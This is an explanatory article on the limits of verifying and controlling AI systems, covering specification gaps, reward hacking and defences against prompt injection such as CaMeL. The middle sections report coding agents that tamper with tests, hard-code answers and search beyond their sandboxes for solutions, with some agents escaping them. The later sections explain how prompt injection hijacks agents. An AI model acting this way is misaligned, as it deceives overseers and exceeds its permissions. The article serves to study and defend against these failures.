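Hardware can also break the assumptions of a correct proof. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values. A proof doesn't cover this if it assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

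Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, is to build systems from simple components that engineers can prove compliant down to the physical level. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, so it could no longer identify itself as genuine. This would make a machine harder to alter after it leaves the factory. Buyers would still have to trust the factory or inspect its work, and inspectors would need access to designs that AI companies usually keep secret.

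According to Ammann, people who receive a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system they are using, and they may need this without seeing confidential information. She treats this as an unsolved problem. She points to existing work on supply-chain security and on cryptographic proofs that reveal only the fact they establish, but says that it needs further development for this purpose.

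### Could AI build the models?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with modelling as well as proof. A language model could write a world model as a program that people can read, suggest specifications, and find cases where two specifications conflict. In 2024, critics doubted that AI would do enough of this before the dangers arrived.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as Claude's work on software libraries shows. Progress on world models is harder to measure because they have no equivalent of a proof checker. People have to test a world model by comparing its predictions with observations, and there are very few observations of the rare disasters that matter most. If the same AI writes the model and proposes the plans, it may make the same mistake in both.

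Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. At the dam, such a tool might reveal that the model leaves out landslides, but geologists would still have to estimate how likely one is.

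## How do specifications fail?

Even with an accurate world model, a proof doesn't show that a plan is safe if the specification is wrong. Suppose a dam's specification limits the water level in the reservoir but doesn't limit flooding in the valley below. A plan that opens every gate at once would meet the specification and flood the valley. The verifier would approve this plan without any mistake in the model or the proof.

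### The sorting example

Sha's sorting example included a check that the program's output was in order, meaning that no item was greater than the one after it. For the input [3, 1, 2], the output [1, 2, 3] passes this check, but so do [7, 8, 9] and an empty list, which has no neighbouring items to compare.

A repaired specification also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Sha's limits on the fast program already ensured this. For [3, 1, 2], the only acceptable output is now [1, 2, 3].

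Even this specification may be too weak for some users. Suppose the shop sorts its orders by date and wants same-day orders to stay in the sequence they arrived in. A program that shuffled each day's orders or took a year to finish would still meet the specification. Nobody could find either gap from the mathematics alone, because it contains no information about what the shop wants.

### Four kinds of specification gap

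A rule can omit a case, measure a stand-in for the real aim, be true for a trivial reason, or change its meaning on the way into formal language. Each of these could happen to the shop's agent:

| Failure | Rule | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | No refund may exceed $100 | The agent issues a $3,000 gift voucher |
| Stand-in for the aim | Close as many complaints as possible | The agent closes complaints without resolving them |
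| Trivially satisfied | Every refund on the manager's list has a signature | The agent pays refunds without listing them |
| Mistranslation | "Pay a refund only if a manager approves it" becomes "if a manager approves a refund, pay it" | The agent pays refunds that no manager approved |

The mistranslation reverses an implication. The shop meant that a refund must be approved before it is paid, but the formal rule only requires approved refunds to be paid, so it also allows unapproved refunds to be paid.

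These categories overlap. The empty list, for example, passes trivially because the sorting rule doesn't mention the input. But it helps to distinguish the categories because they need different checks. Software can detect that a rule applies to nothing, whereas only someone who knows that the shop issues gift vouchers would notice that the refund rule leaves them out.

### Bugs in three verified systems

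Gaps like these also occur in software that experts have verified. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that hold copies of the same data and have to stay consistent. By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

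| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar's servers assumed that the network never loses a message, but they used a method of sending that can |
| Verification tools | 3 | When IronFleet's prover crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not forbid carrying out the same request twice |
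| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, are notoriously hard to implement correctly. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified systems' protocols and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four comparable unverified systems, but they warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, verification seems to have worked where the developers applied it. A verified component can break a proved property only if its code has a mistake and the specification or the tools have a matching mistake that hides it.

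The proofs covered only the verified code. For everything else, the developers relied on assumptions about networks, disks and memory, and one wrong assumption was enough to crash a server or lose data. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs of this kind.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to detect repeated requests. If a computer sends the request "add one" and gets no reply, it has to send the request again, and the server should not add one twice. IronFleet's code did detect repeated requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. They also proved that, under the specification, a single operation on a counter could leave it at any value.

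IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug. They already knew about the omission and did not think linearizability, the guarantee they had proved, covered repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most people building on such a system would expect protection against repeated requests, so the disagreement itself could lead to errors.

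The other faulty specification, in an example program for Chapar, was trivially true. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo, so the developers meant to check that the photo was not missing. They mistakenly checked that the post was not empty. This check could never fail, because the program had just confirmed that the post contained the word "Uploaded".

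### The Wi-Fi handshake

A proof can also leave out a step that another proof depends on. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the network's access point. This handshake confirms that both devices know the password and gives them a new encryption key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post about the standard, describes a 2005 proof that the key is strong and stays secret even if an attacker alters or repeats messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as a device never uses the same nonce twice with one key. A nonce is a number that makes the encryption of each packet different, and the device gets it by counting packets.

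In 2017, researchers disclosed that many Wi-Fi devices could install the same key more than once. Each reinstallation reset the nonce counter, so the device reused old nonces, and an attacker within range could decrypt some of its traffic. Radio interference could cause the same fault without an attacker, because the access point resends a message if it gets no reply.

The 2005 proof was still correct, since the key stayed secret and nobody could forge the handshake. However, its model did not include the step where a device installs the key, so the proof couldn't rule out a second installation. The proofs about encryption covered only what happened after that step, and they assumed that nonces would not repeat. Because the flaw was in the standard, even a device that followed it exactly was likely to be vulnerable.

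Manufacturers repaired their products, but at first nobody had proved that the repairs were sufficient. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presents the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks. The researchers proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret. They also removed the countermeasures from the model and confirmed that the attacks reappeared. This matters because a model that could not represent the attacks would have made any countermeasure look effective.

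### Translating requirements into formal language

People usually state requirements in ordinary language, and developers increasingly use language models to translate them into formal language. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck in verifying agents' plans. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark described the right task.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) obtained these figures in *Planetarium* by having models translate descriptions of simple tasks into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The tasks were stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A conventional program called a planner can read a PDDL problem and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

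A translation can be valid and solvable but wrong. Suppose block 2 is on block 3, and the user wants block 3 on block 2. If the translation swaps the two blocks in the goal, the goal is already true, so the planner correctly returns an empty plan. To detect such mistakes, Zuo and colleagues turned each translation and a correct version into graphs of objects and facts. They added any facts that the goal implied, then tested whether the graphs were identical apart from the objects' names.

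Software could read 96.1% of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. The 34.2% figure came from Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that Zuo and colleagues had trained further for the task. The 24.8% and 34.2% are results for two particular models, not the lowest and highest scores in the field. They also understate the models' understanding, because many translations declared object types that the benchmark's versions of the tasks didn't use. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

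Newer models do much better on the same tasks. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models feedback from automatic checks and let them correct their work. To pass, a translation had to be readable, fit the rules of the task and have a valid solution, and a language model acting as a critic had to accept it. The ranges below compare results with and without a worked example in the prompt, on about 60 problems each:

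| Model | Problems | Passed the checks | Matched the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Planetarium | 50–58% | 27–42% |
| GPT-5.5 | Planetarium | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Planetarium | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | With time or quantities | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With time or quantities | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The survey's figures are therefore out of date for Planetarium's simple tasks. The results for problems with time or quantities are harder to interpret. Zuo and colleagues' method doesn't cover these problems, so Rosa and colleagues compared the text of each translation with a reference version, ignoring only differences in names and order. A translation could fail this comparison and still describe the task correctly. But some failures were real errors, such as leaving out the quantity the plan was supposed to minimise.

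Automatic checks can't establish whether a translation is faithful, because they can't compare it with what the user meant. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 translations by hand, and the critic's verdict matched theirs on only 13. It accepted three wrong translations and rejected eight faithful ones. The test descriptions were also much more precise than a shop owner's instructions to an agent would be. They were fairly formal and close in structure to PDDL, and the models received a correct description of the available actions.

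Dantas and colleagues report that some tools reduce errors by asking the user about ambiguous wording or by splitting a long requirement into parts, but they found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the formal version back to the user in ordinary language so the user can correct it. This could catch the swapped blocks, although the explanation might contain its own mistakes.

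### Specification gaming

A gap in a specification may do little harm if nobody is looking for it. A person asked to sort a list is unlikely to return an empty one, even though an empty list counts as sorted. A computer that searches for the highest score lacks this common sense, so it can exploit any difference between the score and the intended goal. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the score is the reward a model receives in training.

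Suppose the shop's developers try many versions of their agent and keep the one that closes the most complaints. Ten careful versions might each close between 20 and 30 a day, and the highest scorer is probably one of the most useful. But a version that closes every complaint unread might close 500, so the developers would keep that one instead. This can happen without any intention to cheat. The more versions the developers try, the more likely they are to find one that scores high for the wrong reason, as with the AI's search for dam plans.

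In the best-known example, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race.

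### Coding agents and their tests

Developers often train coding agents by rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests. The tests are meant to check that the program is correct, but an agent can also pass them by deleting or changing them, hard-coding answers to the test inputs, or making the program stop early and report success. Training reinforces these tricks as it would a real solution, because both earn the reward.

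*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts that researchers have planted in machine-learning tasks. Across all tasks and models, judges classified the agent's final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate was 82.5% when the training and test data overlapped, and 72.5% when both contained near-copies of the same data. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the overall rate by only about six percentage points.

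The rate was much lower, at 16.3%, for tasks whose data contained no real pattern to learn. But agents often read the test answers in these tasks too, and used them to choose between solutions. Under the judges' instructions, this was not reward hacking if the final solution didn't use the leaked answers and performed no better than chance on new data. The measured rate therefore depends on how researchers define reward hacking.

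A high score on ordinary tests doesn't show whether an agent solved the problem or cheated. ImpossibleBench, a collection of coding tasks, exposes cheating by changing the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, an agent might be told to write a program that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails this test, so an agent that passes must have written its program to treat 2 + 2 as a special case.

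*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with faulty tests of this kind, involving 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially. They also told agents to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if they couldn't complete the task, so agents always had an honest alternative to cheating.

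Training a model to have good values may not solve the problem either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment in which training models to have a particular character did not prevent reward hacking when researchers then trained them on coding tasks that rewarded cheating.

A more reliable approach is to remove the opportunity to cheat. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. In each task, the model had to work out a change that programmers had made in a later version of the code. Gui had deleted the later versions and blocked the network, so the model could not copy the answer. Nearly every model looked for it anyway. The models usually tried to solve the task first. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history for the answer, and sometimes then the rest of the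 computer.

The searches failed because the sandbox held and the answers weren't in it, whereas OpenAI's agents got out and looked for answers on Hugging Face. Gui's results don't show how often models behave like this in everyday work, because the tasks were chosen to be hard enough to trigger it, and attempts were rare on easy problems. Some of the actions Gui counted, such as listing installed software, could have had an innocent purpose.

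Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that accidentally gave them access to the answers. This is plausible, since many such environments are copies of public projects, including their history. But the recordings show only what the models did after training, so they can't establish the cause.

### When an AI writes the specification

An AI that writes the specification as well as the program can make a formal proof worthless. Suppose a developer asks a language model for a verified sorting program. The model could produce any of these:

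- a specification that the output must be in order, with a program that always returns an empty list
- an assumption that the input is already in order, with a program that returns it unchanged
- an assumption that the input has fewer than zero items, with any program at all, since there is no input on which it could fail.

A proof checker would accept all three. If developers reward a model whenever the verifier accepts its work, a weak specification gets the same reward as a strong one and is easier to prove, so training could encourage weak specifications. Weak specifications can also arise by accident, as the empty rule in Moon and Varshney's agent framework did. Researchers have begun to check more than whether the verifier accepts the work. *VerusEval* (2026), for example, evaluates specifications that language models write for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs.

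One useful check comes from mutation testing, in which developers deliberately add small mistakes to a program to find out whether their tests catch them. To check a specification instead, they run the verifier on each altered program. If the verifier accepts a program that behaves wrongly, the specification is too weak. The table applies this to three specifications for sorting, using the input [3, 1, 2, 1]:

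| Deliberate mistake | Output | In order | In order, with the same values | In order, with each value the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort from high to low | [3, 2, 1, 1] | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Return nothing | [] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Drop repeated items | [1, 2, 3] | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

Only the last specification rules out all three mistakes. A program that met the middle specification could lose an order if the shop had two orders for the same amount.

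Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that looks for gaps in IronFleet's specification. It changes conditions, blocks updates to stored data or removes instructions, then runs the verifier again. The tool rediscovered that the specification did not cover repeated requests, but the search was slow, taking an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts for the three functions tested. IronFleet describes its behaviour at two levels of detail, so the tool had to make matching changes to both before the verifier would accept the altered program.

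They also recommend proving consequences of the specification, as they did with the counter, because an absurd consequence can reveal a gap that is hard to see in the text. Ideally, people who did not write the specification would design these checks, since those who wrote it may overlook the same case twice. The verification tools need testing too. If they report success on a plainly false statement, something is wrong.

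An altered program can pass even when the specification has no gap. The change may have no effect on what the program does. Or the specification may deliberately leave that behaviour open, as IronFleet's developers said theirs did, so someone still has to decide what the system's users need.

Mutation testing also can't find a case that both the program and the specification leave out. It works by introducing errors into what the program already does, so it would not have revealed that the software in Uber's test car made no provision for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

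## How do outside attackers get past controls, and which designs still hold?

Outside attackers search for gaps in a control on purpose. They can act on the text a model reads, on a filter that judges its inputs or outputs, or on the weights of an openly released model, which are the numbers that training has set. Each depends on a different assumption:

| What the attacker acts on | Who can do this | Assumption that fails |
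|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Anyone who can write an email, web page or document that the agent opens | The model follows instructions only from the people it works for |
| A filter | Anyone who can keep sending it material | Harmful material resembles what the filter can recognise |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the model keeps its safeguards |

### Prompt injection

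When an email assistant summarises a stranger's message, the model receives the user's request and the message as a single text. In a prompt injection attack, the stranger puts instructions in the message, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The model is then acting on the stranger's behalf, unlike OpenAI's agents, which looked for a way out of their sandboxes on their own.

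In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack named after the language used to give databases commands. In SQL injection, an attacker types something into a web form and the database executes it as part of a command. Programmers can prevent this by setting the command in advance, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as data. A language model does not separate commands from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

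Language models have been described as "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Designers should assume that an attacker who can influence the text the model reads can use every tool the model has, so they should limit those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

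David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger could do.

### Filters and structural rules

Many developers try to detect attacks with a filter, often a small model trained on past attacks. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. A trained filter catches more variations but still makes mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through.

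*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of twelve published defences that relied on models to recognise or resist injected instructions. Most were originally reported to let almost no attacks succeed. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences.

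A rule can block an action without having to recognise an attack. Suppose an email assistant must not send private documents to strangers. A filter would read each outgoing message and judge whether it contained private material, so its decision would depend on the wording. A safer rule would let the assistant send email only to addresses in the company's directory, whatever the message said. This rule can still fail if the directory is wrong or the assistant has another way to share documents, but engineers can look for these faults without predicting what an attacker will write.

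Developers often call both kinds of safeguard "guardrails". *New white paper* (2024), the University of York's introduction to a paper on the subject, suggests that the guardrail idea may be too simple and that safety engineering could offer more specific ways to control risks. Filters can still stop some attacks, and they may be the only option when the text itself is harmful.

### Planning before reading

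In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter principle under which untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their six designs restrict what an agent can do.

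The simplest design in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lets the agent choose actions but never see their results, so it can't read email. Another makes the agent choose all its actions before it reads anything. In an example from Willison's summary of the paper, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to her boss. The agent's plan includes the boss's address before the agent reads the calendar, so a hostile calendar entry could corrupt the message but not change the recipient.

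This doesn't work if the agent has to find the address in untrusted text. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and controls the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name, such as "address", without seeing them. But an attacker might still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, which the privileged model would then use.

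### How CaMeL forwards a document

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, designed CaMeL in 2025 to address this weakness. Suppose a user tells her email assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting." The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes, which other people can edit.

The privileged model sees the request, but not the notes, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Any value derived from the notes keeps a label showing that it came from them. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, also written in ordinary code, to the call's arguments and their labels:

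| Step in the program | Source of the result | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open the meeting notes | A file that others can edit | Always allow |
| Have the quarantined model find the document's name | The notes | No check, because this model has no tools |
| Have the quarantined model find Bob's address | The notes | No check, for the same reason |
| Fetch the document | The user's files, using a name from the notes | Always allow |
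| Send the document to the address | – | Allow if the user trusts the address and its owner may read the document. Otherwise, ask the user |

Instructions planted in the notes can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the file. They could change the address, but the last check would then stop the message or ask the user about it. This works even if neither model notices anything wrong.

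The policy doesn't check whether this is the document Bob requested. If the notes name another document that Bob is allowed to read, CaMeL will send him the wrong one.

### What CaMeL costs and leaves out

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It processed about 2.8 times as much input as the undefended agent and produced 2.7 times as much output.

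Narisetty and colleagues caution that researchers have tested designs like CaMeL mainly against fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made the twelve earlier defences look strong. That is a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate on its own. The claim that untrusted text can't add steps depends less on these tests because it follows from the design, but it holds only if the interpreter works correctly.

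CaMeL has several other limits:

- It doesn't prevent harm from text, such as a misleading summary of a document.
- Information can leak through covert channels, for example through an error that stops the program.
- It trusts the user's request, so the labels are wrong from the start if she pastes in a stranger's text.
- Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who receive too many requests for approval may stop reading them.

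A fixed program also suits some tasks better than others. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They created 60 tasks that all do, for example because a shopping site asks the agent to log in before it can pay. The table gives results for GPT-4o, except that SecAlign is a version of the model Llama 3.3 70B:

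| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training to resist injected instructions | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Progent | Tool permissions that change during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
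| DRIFT | Initial plan, with checks on later changes | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks, so its perfect security score means little here. The filters did not reliably distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. ProtectAI blocked nearly all useful work, while PromptGuard2 missed many attacks and discarded a tool's whole output whenever it detected one.

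Li and colleagues consider trained resistance more practical. But a 9% attack success rate is high for an agent that can spend money, and the trained model offers no guarantee against new attacks. Li and colleagues also told every agent not to ask the user for confirmation. This removed part of CaMeL's design, which asks the user when a policy can't settle a case, although they attribute CaMeL's failure to its fixed program.

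### Extending CaMeL

A program can handle some surprises if it includes a branch for each one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. Text on the screen couldn't add actions, but misleading content could still make the program take the wrong branch. Policies are also harder to write for these agents, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

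If a program is written in advance, software can check all of it before it runs. CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the whole program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to examine every possible path through them. The checker can verify that an agent asks for approval before disconnecting a computer, or that the agent eventually closes every support ticket it opens. The second requirement is not a safety property, so Schneider's monitors can't enforce it. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The translation simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe programs.

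CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent treats the agent that calls it as its user. If the first agent's request includes text from an untrusted source, the second agent's privileged model reads that text as a trusted instruction. The combined system is then unsafe even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules. OpenAI's sandbox and package service were also unsafe in combination.

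Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels on the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it alone and 0.0% with the new channels. The improvement from 0.2% is small, but the new channels restore a lost guarantee. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new channels, though the drop was smaller for more capable models.

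Google has adopted some of these ideas for the agent in its Chrome browser, as Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Chrome's planning model reads web pages, so it can respond to what it finds, but an attacker can use those pages to influence it. A second model, which doesn't see the pages' unfiltered content, can veto each proposed action. The browser also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. This limit still depends partly on a model's judgement, because a version of the second model decides whether a new site is relevant. The browser asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites. A filter also scans each page, though Parker says it "cannot flag everything".

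### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

These designs work only if the people running the system keep them in place. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the developer's filters or train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

Manheim and Homewood count this retraining as circumvention of a control, not the absence of one, so a developer who documents trained refusals should list retraining as a way they can fail. Trained refusals last only if no one who can alter the weights removes them, and a developer who publishes the weights can no longer ensure this. The refusals may still protect ordinary users of unaltered copies, but the developer can't rely on them against someone determined to remove them.

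Manheim and Homewood don't conclude that developers should never publish weights. They say that the decision requires an argument for one of three claims:

- Nobody can misuse the model in certain ways.
- Misuse by other people is not the developer's responsibility.
- The foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits of open development.

To support the first claim, a developer would have to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because tests of the original version would partly measure its refusals. The second claim is about blame and does nothing to reduce the harm. The third is the usual argument for open-source software, but it requires predicting how people will use copies that the developer can't recall. Manheim and Homewood add that the case for release may soon change for the most advanced models.

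A company that runs an open-weight model can still put it in a sandbox or use a design like CaMeL, which would protect the company from hostile text. Neither would stop a person who controls the whole system and wants to cause harm. Any limit on that person has to be in a system they can't change, such as a bank's own cap on transfers or a DNA synthesiser that rejects unsigned orders.

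## Is complete control mathematically impossible?

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out complete control of a sufficiently capable AI, even if engineers repair a sandbox or filter each time someone gets past it. Most of their arguments build on a theorem about computer programs that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Rice's theorem concerns questions about what programs do, such as "Does this program ever output a password?" If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which a computer can settle by counting.

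The theorem follows from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. If a perfect halting test existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the test to its own code, then runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop, and stops if the test predicts that it will run forever. The test would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

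A perfect test for harm can't exist either, because it would solve the halting problem. To learn whether some program Q stops, a programmer could write a new program with two steps:

1. Run Q, with no connection to the outside world.
2. If Q stops, do something harmful.

The new program does harm if and only if Q stops, so a perfect harm test would also show whether Q stops. Running Q cannot always show this, because a program that is still running after a year might still stop later.

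### What Alfonseca and colleagues assume

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), applies this argument to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. Keeping the machine switched off would prevent the harm, but it wouldn't count as containment because it would block harmless actions too.

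They prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. To extend this to a superintelligence, they make three further assumptions:

- The superintelligence can run any program that an idealised computer with unlimited memory could run.
- Its input, the state of the world, can include any such program and any data for it.
- Its programming language contains at least one explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time.

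The last assumption makes the proof simple, but it also suggests a defence. If harm always came from one recognisable operation, a reference monitor could refuse that operation whenever the program requested it, without having to predict the program's behaviour. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about judging a program before it runs. In practice, harm seldom comes from one recognisable operation, so a monitor would still depend on a good specification.

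The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected to the paper's conclusion in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved.

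An example from Alfonseca and colleagues' paper has since illustrated the objection. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols of any program its size before it stops. No single method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether some programs with only five internal states ever stopped, but in 2024 a group of researchers settled every five-state case with a machine-checked proof.

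### Rulebooks and certificates

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines what a gatekeeper can establish about programs that an AI submits. The gatekeeper may read each program and has unlimited time. It uses one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. A rulebook covers a program only if there is a certificate for it, meaning finite evidence that a checking procedure can accept or reject in finite time. For example, a certificate that a program opens a safe could be the number of the step at which it does so, which the gatekeeper can check by running the program up to that step.

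The main theorem covers three rules:

| Rule | Can a rulebook cover every violation and nothing else? | Can a rulebook cover every compliant program and nothing else? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

For safe programs, the proof again uses a program that runs Q and does something forbidden if Q stops. A certificate that this program is safe would also show that Q never stops. If a rulebook had such a certificate for every Q that runs forever, anyone could solve the halting problem by running Q while searching for the certificate, because eventually either Q would stop or the search would find the certificate.

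Even a short, readable program can pose this difficulty. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved or disproved, is true.

Longer rulebooks don't solve the problem. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook fails to certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something unsafe if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be false, so the rulebook doesn't contain one, and the program searches forever without doing anything unsafe.

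All three rules can be checked if programs have a time limit and the customer rule covers a fixed number of customers. If programs may run for at most a million steps, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it for a million steps in a sandbox. But no checker can always be both right and much faster than this, because a program can run the checker on itself and do the opposite of the checker's prediction before its time is up. Real computers have finite memory, which makes these questions decidable in principle, but the time needed in the worst case can double with each extra bit of memory.

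These results concern the worst case and don't estimate how often it occurs. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. A trial run of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest tested. A run of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Hard cases therefore seem rare among random programs, but that offers little protection against an AI trying to get a harmful program approved, since it could delay the harm on purpose.

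### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) argues that some safe behaviour contains too much information for a given verifier to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

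Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI (the input, the output and the policy) as a string of bits x. The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements, and a computer can list its proofs one by one. By the theorem, if n is large enough, the theory can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

To see why, suppose the theory did prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could go through the theory's proofs in order, stop at the first proof of a statement of this form, and output its x. If the program had 10,000 bits, plus about 20 to write down n, it would produce x from roughly 10,020 bits. But according to the statement, every program that outputs x has more than a million bits. The theory would therefore have proved something false, which contradicts the assumption that it proves only true statements.

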